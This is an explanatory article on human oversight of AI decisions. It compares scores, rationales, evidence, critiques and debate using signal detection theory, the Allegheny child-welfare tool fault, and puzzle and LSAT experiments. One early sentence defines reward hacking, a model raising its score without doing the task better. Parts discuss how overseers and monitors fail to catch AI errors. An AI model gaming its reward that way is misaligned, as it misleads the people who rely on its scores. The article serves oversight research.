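# Scores or reasons: what helps people catch an AI's mistakes

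## What a score leaves out, and how to tell whether that matters

Human oversight of AI means having a person watch what an AI system decides and step in when a decision is wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists eligibility for social benefits, medical diagnoses, recruitment and credit approvals among the decisions that organisations increasingly automate. The overseer, who in some experiments is a weaker AI, must decide whether to accept each output. Overseers usually cannot redo the work, so they depend on what the system shows them, which may be a bare number, a paragraph of reasons or the documents behind the decision. No single form of display is best at helping people catch the AI's mistakes in every setting, and much of the difficulty in comparing them lies in properly measuring how much each one helps.

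Suppose a bank's AI system reviews an application for a €15,000 loan and concludes that the bank should refuse it. The system has mistakenly counted a car loan that the applicant paid off in March as an open debt. It could present its conclusion to the loan officer in any of six forms.

| Form | What the loan officer sees |
|---|---|
| Score: a single number that sums up the judgment | Risk of default: 72 out of 100 |
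| Verdict: the bare answer | Refuse |
| Rationale: the AI's reasons for its own verdict | Refuse. Existing debts already take 45% of the applicant's monthly income, and a new loan would push this past the bank's limit. |
| Evidence: source material without the AI's conclusion | Payslips, a list of debts, and a March bank statement with the final payment on a car loan |
| Critique: text that points out flaws in an output | The 45% figure includes a car loan. The March statement suggests that the applicant has repaid it. |
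| Debate: two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge | One system argues for refusal from the debt figure, the other for approval from the March statement |

In this invented case, the rationale repeats the mistake in good prose. The evidence exposes the mistake only if the officer reads the March statement. The critique points out the mistake directly, although it could just as well have disputed a correct figure.

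A confidence is a score for how likely the AI's own verdict is to be right. Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate, with one AI arguing for one answer before the judge and nobody arguing back. Developers also use scores to train other models. A reward model produces these scores, and reward hacking is when the model in training learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

### What the law expects of overseers

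The EU's AI Act will legally require this kind of oversight for high-risk systems. Under *Article 14* of the consolidated text, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending regulation (EUR-Lex), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

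Article 14 does not prescribe a form for the output. The EDPS recommends giving operators both confidence scores, so that they can assess how reliable an output is, and a clear rationale, so that they can judge whether the logic behind it is sound. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. A written reason beside each category might have led them to question incorrect categories, but it might also have made them more comfortable with all of them.

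### The case for richer displays, and its limits

The argument for showing more than a number has a short mathematical form. Let Y be the truth about a case (for the loan, whether the applicant would repay), let R be the AI's rationale, and let S be a score that the system computes from R. Mutual information, written I(Y;R), measures how far knowing R reduces uncertainty about Y. Then

I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;R).

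Mathematicians call this the data processing inequality. Anyone who has R can compute S from it, so S adds nothing. S is as informative as R only if it preserves everything in R that bears on Y, and a single number seldom does, because many different rationales lead to the same score. A risk of 72 could stem from high debts or from a short employment history. An officer who knows about the repaid car loan can correct the judgment if it rests on debts but has nothing to correct if it rests on employment history, and the score doesn't show which it was.

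A score can also hide the AI's own uncertainty. When a language model grades a summary from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each grade, and evaluators usually keep only the most likely one. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that different states of belief can then produce the same score. A model that puts 90% on a 4 and 10% on a 3 will output a 4, and so will a model that puts 40% on a 4, 35% on a 3 and 25% on a 2. *TrustJudge* proposes reporting the probability-weighted average, which separates these two cases (3.9 against 3.15). But the average also loses information, since certainty of a 3 and an even split between 1 and 5 both come out as 3.

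So far this favours the rationale, but the inequality describes an ideal reader with unlimited time and computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows why that matters, using the example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text are equally informative to a reader with unlimited computing power, who can always break the code. To anybody else the encrypted version is nearly useless. The paper therefore measures information by how much the material improves the best prediction a given reader can make with the methods they can actually apply. On this measure, processing can create usable information, as decryption does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the same criticism of classical information theory and proposes another measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.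 An officer with forty seconds per file may well get more from a good number than from the two pages of reasoning that a system distilled into it.

Xu and colleagues also assume that readers can ignore whatever doesn't help them, so extra material never makes a prediction worse. People can't always do this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier experiments in which people and AI were about equally good at a task. Explanations appeared to make people rely more on the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong, and when the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it.

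The researchers attribute this to effort. They argue that people weigh the work of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it, and won't check an explanation if doing so takes as long as the task itself. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On hard mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had one. Easier explanations and higher pay for accuracy each reduced these mistakes further. But a wrong path through a maze visibly runs into a wall, and few loan decisions can be checked so easily.

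The inequality also applies only when the system computes the score from the rationale. Often the score comes from elsewhere, such as the probability that the model assigns to its own verdict. Suppose the loan system gives its refusal a 55% chance of being right. An officer who sees that score knows to open the file. The rationale in the table would be worded just as firmly if the score were 95%, so the score contains information that the rationale omits.

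Mathematics alone, then, cannot show which form is better for human readers. That requires experiments that measure how well readers are informed separately from how much they are persuaded.

### Telling right verdicts from wrong ones

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Error recovery is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects. With a yes-or-no verdict, rejecting a wrong answer corrects it, so error recovery and the overreliance rate add up to 100%. With more than two possible answers, an overseer can reject one wrong answer and settle on another, so the two can add up to less.

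None of these figures means much by itself. An overseer can achieve perfect error recovery by rejecting everything, or avoid underreliance by accepting everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how observers pick out a signal from noise, can address this problem. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* as a framework for how well people detect an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring as a search for cues, which people can miss if the interface is badly designed or they have too little time.

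The theory works as follows. Each verdict leaves the overseer with some impression of how sound it is. Right verdicts look sounder on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The overseer sets a threshold and accepts whatever looks sounder than that. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of right verdicts that the overseer accepts and F the share of wrong verdicts that the overseer accepts. The standard estimates, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out compactly, are

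d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formulas assume bell curves of equal width for both groups. A d′ of 0 means that the overseer accepts right and wrong verdicts at the same rate and so cannot tell them apart. A negative c means a general readiness to accept, a positive c a general readiness to reject.

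Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One group of overseers sees its verdicts with scores, and another sees the same verdicts with rationales.

| | With scores | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (H) | 80% (64 of 80) | 90% (72 of 80) |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (F) | 50% (10 of 20) | 66% (13.2 of 20) |
| Errors caught | 10 of 20 | 6.8 of 20 |
| Final accuracy | 74% | 78.8% |
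| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.42 | −0.85 |

Rationales raise overseers' accuracy by almost five points, but overseers who read them catch about a third fewer errors. The rationales barely change how well overseers tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Instead, they make overseers' criterion for accepting a verdict twice as lenient. Because four verdicts in five are right, accepting more verdicts of both kinds raises accuracy, so accuracy alone would make the rationales look helpful.

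With an informative rationale, overseers might instead accept 88% of right verdicts and 37% of wrong ones. That would raise d′ to about 1.5 and leave c at −0.42. Accuracy would reach 83%, and overseers would catch 12.6 of the 20 errors.

Accuracy is also a weak measure here because an overseer who accepts every verdict scores 80%, better than either group in the table, but catches no mistakes. With a d′ of 0.84, even the threshold that maximises accuracy yields just under 81%, and it accepts almost nine in ten of the wrong verdicts. When an AI is usually right and its overseers are only moderately good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, maximising accuracy means accepting nearly every verdict.

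Leniency is not always a fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard result that the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. It therefore defines overreliance as "a criterion too lenient for the stakes". In the worked example, the scores let 10 errors through and lead to 16 needless rejections, while the rationales let 13.2 through and lead to 8. The rationales are the better choice as long as a missed error does less than two and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection. Above that ratio the scores are better, even though accuracy is five points lower with them. The ratio is open to argument for a loan, but it is surely far above two and a half for a missed tumour.

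Actual overseers do not always lean towards accepting the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on matters from skin cancer to faked videos. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Put into the formulas, these rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, which indicate weak discernment and a marked readiness to stick with one's own view. These figures leave out cases where the person agreed with the AI from the start, so they are not directly comparable with the worked example. Four of the datasets also included conditions with explanations, sixteen in all, which showed no clear pattern in either d′ or c.

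### What a fair test needs

A comparison between two displays must use the same verdicts in both. This is easy to get wrong with language models, because asking a model to explain itself can change its answer. Any difference between the groups may then come from better verdicts instead of better oversight. The experimenter must also know the truth in every case to calculate H and F. Field data often lack this information. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Finally, the experimenter must report results separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong, since a single accuracy figure can hide a drop in the number of errors people catch.

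*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that meets all of these conditions, although its overseers were five language models, not people. Each of the 19 tasks included a user's request for a restaurant, a set of customer reviews, and a recommendation that either was correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. Within each task, the researchers kept the recommendation and the review text fixed. They varied how detailed an account the recommending assistant appeared to give of its own checking, from none to a step-by-step walkthrough that falsely claimed to have verified the requirement the recommendation broke. They also varied whether a label showed which restaurant each review was about.

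The overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations however elaborate the account was, despite earlier concern that they would be gullible. This is less surprising given that they could always see the review that exposed the error. However, longer accounts made some overseers reject more of the correct recommendations. The most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of them to rejecting 96%, while the two frontier models in the study barely changed. The criterion had shifted again, this time towards rejection. (Chen and colleagues count a rejection as the positive response, so their c has the opposite sign to the one used here.) A test that recorded only how many errors the overseers caught would have missed this effect.

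The number of wrong verdicts in a test also matters. Experimenters often include few because good systems make few errors. If an overseer catches all of them or none, the rate is 0 or 100%, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual fix, which adds half a case to each count, and recommends estimating sensitivity across several items. The fix makes the formula usable but doesn't make the estimate more precise. If each overseer sees only five wrong verdicts, a single case changes F by 20 points, more than the gap between 50% and 66% in the worked example.

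## A child-welfare hotline where some risk scores were wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, its staff have decided which reports to investigate with the help of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that gives them a risk score but no reasons. Until February 2019, a technical fault distorted many of these scores without the staff knowing. Researchers later obtained both the scores staff saw and the scores the tool should have shown. These data are a rare record of how people respond to right and wrong scores in real decisions.

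### From a phone call to a number

A call screener speaks to the caller, looks up the family in the county's databases and writes a report. This takes an average of 25 to 35 minutes, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). The tool then computes its score from hundreds of items in the same databases, including criminal justice, behavioural health and earlier child-welfare records.

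*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the version of the tool in use when the fault occurred. One model estimated the probability that the county would later remove the child from home, and another estimated the probability of a further report about the child. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. A 17 could therefore mean that a toddler was likely to be placed in foster care, or that someone was likely to call again about a teenager.

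The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and closing it without an investigation requires the supervisor's approval. The caseworkers who visit the family never see the score. State law requires an investigation of every abuse allegation, so the tool matters only for less severe reports, such as neglect, truancy or drug use by a parent.

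Screeners have information that the model lacks. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing 13 of the hotline's screeners and supervisors. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative, whom the model could not take into account. Workers also recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other and so drive up the score.

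### What staff did with the wrong scores

Some scores were wrong because the tool's live database queries returned zeros in place of counts or yes-or-no indicators, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a reanalysis also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, tabulated the effect on 10,946 reports. Just over half showed a score that was too low, about a quarter one that was too high, and the rest the correct one. Most errors were small, with only 10% of cases off by more than five points. But the fault also removed the mandatory label from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it, and added it to 41 others by mistake.

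In the original study, De-Arteaga and colleagues grouped reports by the score that staff had seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. These rates give a sensitivity, d′, of roughly 0.8. Staff investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

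Staff were much less likely to correct scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports that correctly showed the same number. Where the tool displayed a mandatory label, they investigated 66% of reports overall and 57% of those with a mistaken label, which is still most of them. The study cites this gap as evidence that people override wrong labels. But if only about 41 labels were mistaken, as in the reanalysis, the margin of error on the 57% is around 15 points either way, so the gap could easily be chance.

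The more cautious reanalysis finds strong evidence that staff still caught risky cases when the score was too low, and a slight tendency to follow the mandatory label when it was wrong. Caseworkers' investigations support the first result. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Caseworkers don't see the score, so their findings are a partly independent check on the hotline's choices.

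None of this shows that anyone noticed an error. The fault did not affect families at random. Fogliato and colleagues found that the families whose scores were too low were in fact at higher risk, so a screener who read the file and ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern. But staff did not ignore the scores entirely. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 71% of the reports that merited the mandatory label, up from 58%.

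The "correct" score is also only the score the tool should have displayed, and it could still be wrong about a child. As with a refused loan, nobody learned what would have happened if staff had investigated a report they closed, so the data are not enough to calculate a true error-recovery rate. The data also come from a single agency.

Everyone saw the same kind of display, so the study cannot show whether reasons would have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have led staff to trust the summary and stop checking the databases.

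The researchers also wondered whether the results depended on screeners who had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova found that newer screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior colleagues' did, but found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for wrong scores.

### Working with an unexplained score

The county told staff little about how the model worked, for fear that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff tried to work it out anyway, by betting on the next score or running the tool again with one family member left out. Their guesses were often good, but many wrongly believed that more people in a report always meant a higher score. The model actually gave additional children a negative weight, so a screener who discounts a large family's score for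 this reason may be correcting for an error the model didn't make.

Some staff also agreed with scores they thought were wrong. An analytics team reviewed how often staff overrode the mandatory label, and several workers felt they had to keep the number down. Each override also required a written explanation, which the designers had intended to prompt reflection. Staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Agreement with an AI can therefore reflect workplace pressure as much as trust, and a better display would do little to reduce that pressure.

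Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, seem to use only part of the scale on a similar tool. That tool also gives scores from 1 to 20, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), which helped to develop it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions there. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool put too much weight on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it.

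A score can still improve decisions. In a randomised trial of algorithmic support for child-protection workers (N = 4,681), Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found that access to the tool reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest the tool shifted their attention to information that complemented the score. The trial compared having the tool with not having it, and did not test different ways of presenting its output.

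Allegheny County introduced a second version of its tool in December 2018. Since then, staff have investigated more of the high-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones than before the tool existed, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), which summarizes work by Stanford researchers. Other policies changed over the same period, so the tool may not account for all of the change. The county's undated overview, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use.

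### Automation bias and graded alarms

Research on automation bias, much of it from aircraft cockpits, distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. The hotline's staff largely avoided errors of omission. The mistaken mandatory labels are the best evidence of errors of commission.

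De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure made automation bias worse, while holding people accountable for their decisions reduced it. Screeners had about half an hour per call, far more than many overseers get. Their professional training may also have helped, as it seems to help clinicians resist wrong AI advice better than lay people do.

Designers of warning systems have long faced a similar choice between a verdict and a score. A conventional alarm is either on or off, while a likelihood alarm gives graded warnings, for instance in different colours, according to how probable the danger is. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested likelihood alarms on people who had to monitor a set of numbers while performing a tracking task. They found that the graded warnings could help people divide their attention between the two tasks and did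 not necessarily add to their mental load. But to catch a wrong alarm, people need to know where to look and also have something to check the alarm against.

The Allegheny tool combines both types. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a score shown with a red, yellow and green thermometer. The mandatory label adds an on-off alarm. The label may have been harder to resist because it was binary, or because overriding it required a supervisor's approval and a form. The hotline data cannot separate these explanations.

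### When an AI's view is not a second opinion

Hotline staff could correct a faulty score that came without reasons because they had information the score didn't reflect. They had the phone call and the county's databases, which still held the correct records while the tool was reading zeros. If a record itself had been wrong, searching the databases wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the score and the search would both have relied on that record.

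Treating such agreement as independent confirmation is called correlation neglect. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, studies a scan and concludes that the odds of a tumour are 3 to 1. An AI that relies on exactly the same features of the scan reports the same odds. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as independent evidence multiplies the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

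Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this makes decisions worse. In their model, the person and the AI each have cues, which are separate pieces of evidence about the right answer. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

Suppose that the person has ten equally informative cues and the AI has five, four of which the person has already seen, so that λ is 0.8. Together they have eleven different cues. A person who adds the AI's evidence to their own as if all of it were new gives the four shared cues double weight. With weights w, the cues are worth only as much as

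(Σw)² / Σw² = 15² / 23 ≈ 9.8

equally weighted ones. This person would have been slightly more accurate alone, even though the AI contributed something new.

In general, a more capable AI can make a person who neglects correlation less accurate when the overlap λ is above 1 − β/2, where β is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence. At full trust (β = 1), the threshold is one half. It is higher for someone who trusts the AI less, so some distrust can protect against double-counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows, in an earlier model, that correlation neglect does not reduce accuracy when there is no overlap. Information that a screener gets only from the caller is close to that case.

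It is less clear how often people double-count an AI's evidence in practice. Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. People's own evidence overlapped too little with the AI's to give a good estimate of this double-counting, known as correlation neglect. The data showed more clearly that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. AI assistance raised their accuracy by 21 points, but GPT-4o alone would have done better than the people it was helping.

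Zewe (2026) describes one possible remedy in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's news report on the research. When a radiologist is likely to mistake the AI's agreement for confirmation, the interface could show how uncertain the AI is and suggest looking for other evidence.

The model cannot show whether scores or reasons are better, because it assumes that a recommendation, a probability and a written explanation all convey the AI's evidence equally well. But people can allow for overlap between the AI's evidence and their own only if they know what the AI's judgment is based on, which a score alone doesn't show. One Allegheny screener asked to see the three factors that had most influenced each score. Such a list could help screeners separate what the tool adds from what they have already considered, although Kawakami and colleagues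 did not test one.

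## A probability against a written explanation, on puzzles and on law-school questions

The Allegheny screener who wanted to see three factors beside each score was asking for reasons as well as a number. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities with written explanations directly in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Science and technology students solved two kinds of problem with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, they corrected more of the AI's mistakes when they saw probabilities than when they read explanations. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, they corrected more with explanations. The evidence from the logic questions is much stronger.

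### Visual puzzles

The puzzles came from RAVEN, a set of computer-generated problems modeled on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test. Each shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last cell empty, and the solver picks which of eight options completes the pattern.

In one study, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. This order separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of the explanation, which was either text written by a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's answer. Explanations made students more confident in their answers, but no more accurate than they had been after seeing the AI's answer alone.

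Another study divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked without AI. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map, or a probability for each of the eight candidate answers. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them.

Students corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers (about 13 of 80) when they had written explanations and 37.5% (30 of 80) when they had probabilities. The differences across the conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). Each student saw only four wrong answers, so a single extra correction moves that student's rate by 25 points.

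A bigger problem is that the groups judged different answers. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, and the probabilities came from DCNet, an image model. The researchers picked separate puzzles for each group so that every group would see six right answers and four wrong ones. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot than Claude's. The puzzle study is therefore a weak reason to prefer probabilities to explanations.

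The paper's claims have become more cautious. The April 2026 version described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI but don't improve their performance, and sometimes harm it. An August revision gave the paper its current title and the subtitle *Different Strategies for Different Tasks*. According to the new abstract, no form of support did significantly better on the puzzles than the AI's answer alone. The abstract still reports the highest accuracy and error recovery for probabilities, but only as a description of the sample.

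Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody had to interpret the probabilities. Their rule keeps DCNet's answer when the probabilities of its top two candidates differ by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise uses the student's answer. This gave the highest accuracy on the puzzles, but the calculation reuses answers from the 20 students who saw probabilities, so it is not a separate test. Because the rule overrides the student whenever the gap is more than 10 points, it also gives people no chance to catch the AI's confident mistakes.

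### Law-school questions

For the logic questions, 80 students in four groups saw an answer from ChatGPT-5. One group saw only the answer. The other three also saw the model's probabilities, the model's explanations, or explanations by human experts.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Final accuracy | AI's wrong answers corrected | AI's right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 27.5% | 62.5% |
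| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% | 55% |
| The model's explanations | 72.5% | 47.5% | 89% |

The last column follows from the other two, because the model was right on 60% of the questions. If p is the share of right answers kept and r is the share of wrong answers corrected, then

accuracy = 0.6p + 0.4r.

With explanations, students kept more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. This suggests the explanations helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, because students who had only become readier to accept the AI's answers would have corrected fewer of the wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′) can't be calculated exactly, since a student who rejects one wrong answer may choose another, but it would be about 1.2 even if students accepted every wrong answer they failed to correct.

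Students who saw the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than any other group, and were the only group to beat the 60% they could have scored by copying every answer. Students who saw only the AI's answer replaced many of its right answers with wrong ones, and corrected its mistakes about as often as they would have by guessing randomly among four options. Even with the explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

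The probabilities did not help students tell which answers to doubt, because ChatGPT-5 usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not it was right. On the puzzles, DCNet spread its probabilities more widely, and they matched its accuracy more closely.

DCNet's probabilities came from the network's internal outputs, while ChatGPT-5 stated its own when prompted. Cohen and colleagues did not adjust either set to match how often the model was right. The results for the two tasks therefore differ partly because the probabilities were worse on the logic questions, not only because the explanations were better.

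### When checking is easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. It argues that whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached that answer matters much less.

The paper compares this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may require a very long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection. A highlighted path through a maze is also easy to check, as is a quotation from a trusted source that answers a factual question.

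Many explanations offer no such check. A system that judges a film review as positive might highlight the praise in its opening lines. The highlights can accurately show what influenced the system, but a reader who looks only at them will miss a damning last paragraph. A bad explanation also doesn't prove the answer is wrong. If the highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall, another route may still lead to the same exit.

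Fok and Weld tabulated 29 comparisons from earlier studies. By their reading, explanations helped people do better than both the AI and unaided people in only five, and in all five the explanation made the answer checkable. This supports the theory that explanations help when they let people check the answer, but they judged which explanations were checkable after the results were known. Without a separate measure of how hard an explanation is to check, almost any result could be made to fit the theory.

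The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues supply such a measure, because the researchers controlled the effort directly by changing the size of the maze and the form of the explanation. Some people saw the path highlighted, while others got written directions such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze. The easier an explanation was to check, the more it reduced overreliance. In the researchers' cost-benefit account, checking must be possible, as in the verifiability theory, and also worth the trouble.

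Both accounts fit the visual puzzles reasonably well. An explanation might be that the number of triangles increases by one across each row. A student can check this only after matching the words to the shapes, much as with written directions through a maze. In the April version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues similarly argued that translating text into images burdens visual memory.

The puzzle explanations also covered only the answer the AI chose. A RAVEN puzzle usually combines several rules, so a candidate answer can have the right number of triangles but the wrong shading. An explanation that mentions only the number would then be misleading, even though people could check it and find it true.

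For the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 was prompted to write one or two sentences on each of the four options. Suppose a question presents the argument that a new bus route reduced traffic, because traffic fell after the route opened, and asks which fact would weaken it. The AI wrongly chooses "The buses run every ten minutes." An explanation of that choice alone might sound reasonable. But if the explanation also covers another option, which describes a large factory closing in the same month, a student can see that this option is the better answer.

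Fok and Weld had predicted something like this but had not tested it. They imagined a person trying to find which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. Showing the path to the AI's chosen exit wouldn't help much, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two. Showing the shortest path to each exit would let the person simply compare them. The LSAT result fits this prediction.

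The LSAT result does not prove either account. The logic questions differed from the puzzles in the type of problem, the number of options, the AI models and the scope of the explanations, and any of these could have contributed to the reversal. A better test would use the same questions and AI answers, and vary only whether the explanation covers one option or all of them.

### When experts argue for the wrong answer

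In the LSAT study, accuracy was 55.5% with expert explanations and 72.5% with the model's own. The expert explanations came from an earlier experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether explanations add anything to a confidence score.

Many studies had found that explanations raised people's accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than people were. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help about 75%. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

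The researchers therefore chose problems that people and the AI solved about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer LSAT questions. Some worked alone, others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and further groups also saw explanations. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions.

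Showing people the AI's confidence without an explanation worked well. On the beer reviews, people who saw it scored 89%, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly raise accuracy further in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations made people about five points more accurate when the AI was wrong, though most people could already spot those mistakes without help.

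These confidence scores were more useful than the probabilities ChatGPT-5 gave. For the reviews, the researchers had adjusted the scores to match the AI's actual accuracy. Some participants described using a cut-off, such as accepting any answer above 85%. Explanations therefore had to improve on a score that already helped people decide when to trust the AI.

How the researchers produced the LSAT explanations probably mattered too. They took the explanation for each correct answer from a test-preparation book. The book had none for the wrong answers, so one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each. When the AI was wrong, people could read a competent case for the wrong answer. ChatGPT-5 was prompted to describe each option and relate it to the question, which is closer to informing readers than to arguing for one answer.

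Cohen and colleagues' comparison suggests that this difference matters, since explanations from two sources had very different effects on the same kind of question. The comparison is not conclusive, because students also found the model's explanations clearer than the experts', and the wording differed in other ways. But the result is hard to explain by the subject of the questions alone, because people could check the reasoning on logic questions in both experiments, and only one kind of text seems to have helped them do it.

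In the older experiment, few people tried to check the AI's answers. Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of participants' comments on how they had used the AI. Among those who said they had used the explanations, about 17% of the people judging reviews had used them to check the AI's answers, compared with only 2% of those answering LSAT questions. The researchers suggest that checking an LSAT argument was too much work, as the cost-benefit account would predict.

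They also tried explaining two answers instead of one when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one, which is harder when there are several others to choose from. Fok and Weld discuss another approach, in which the system presents evidence for and against several options without recommending any.

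### Two confident answers to a trivia question

A confidence score can also mislead when people must choose between several AI systems. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, each team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an agent's answer.

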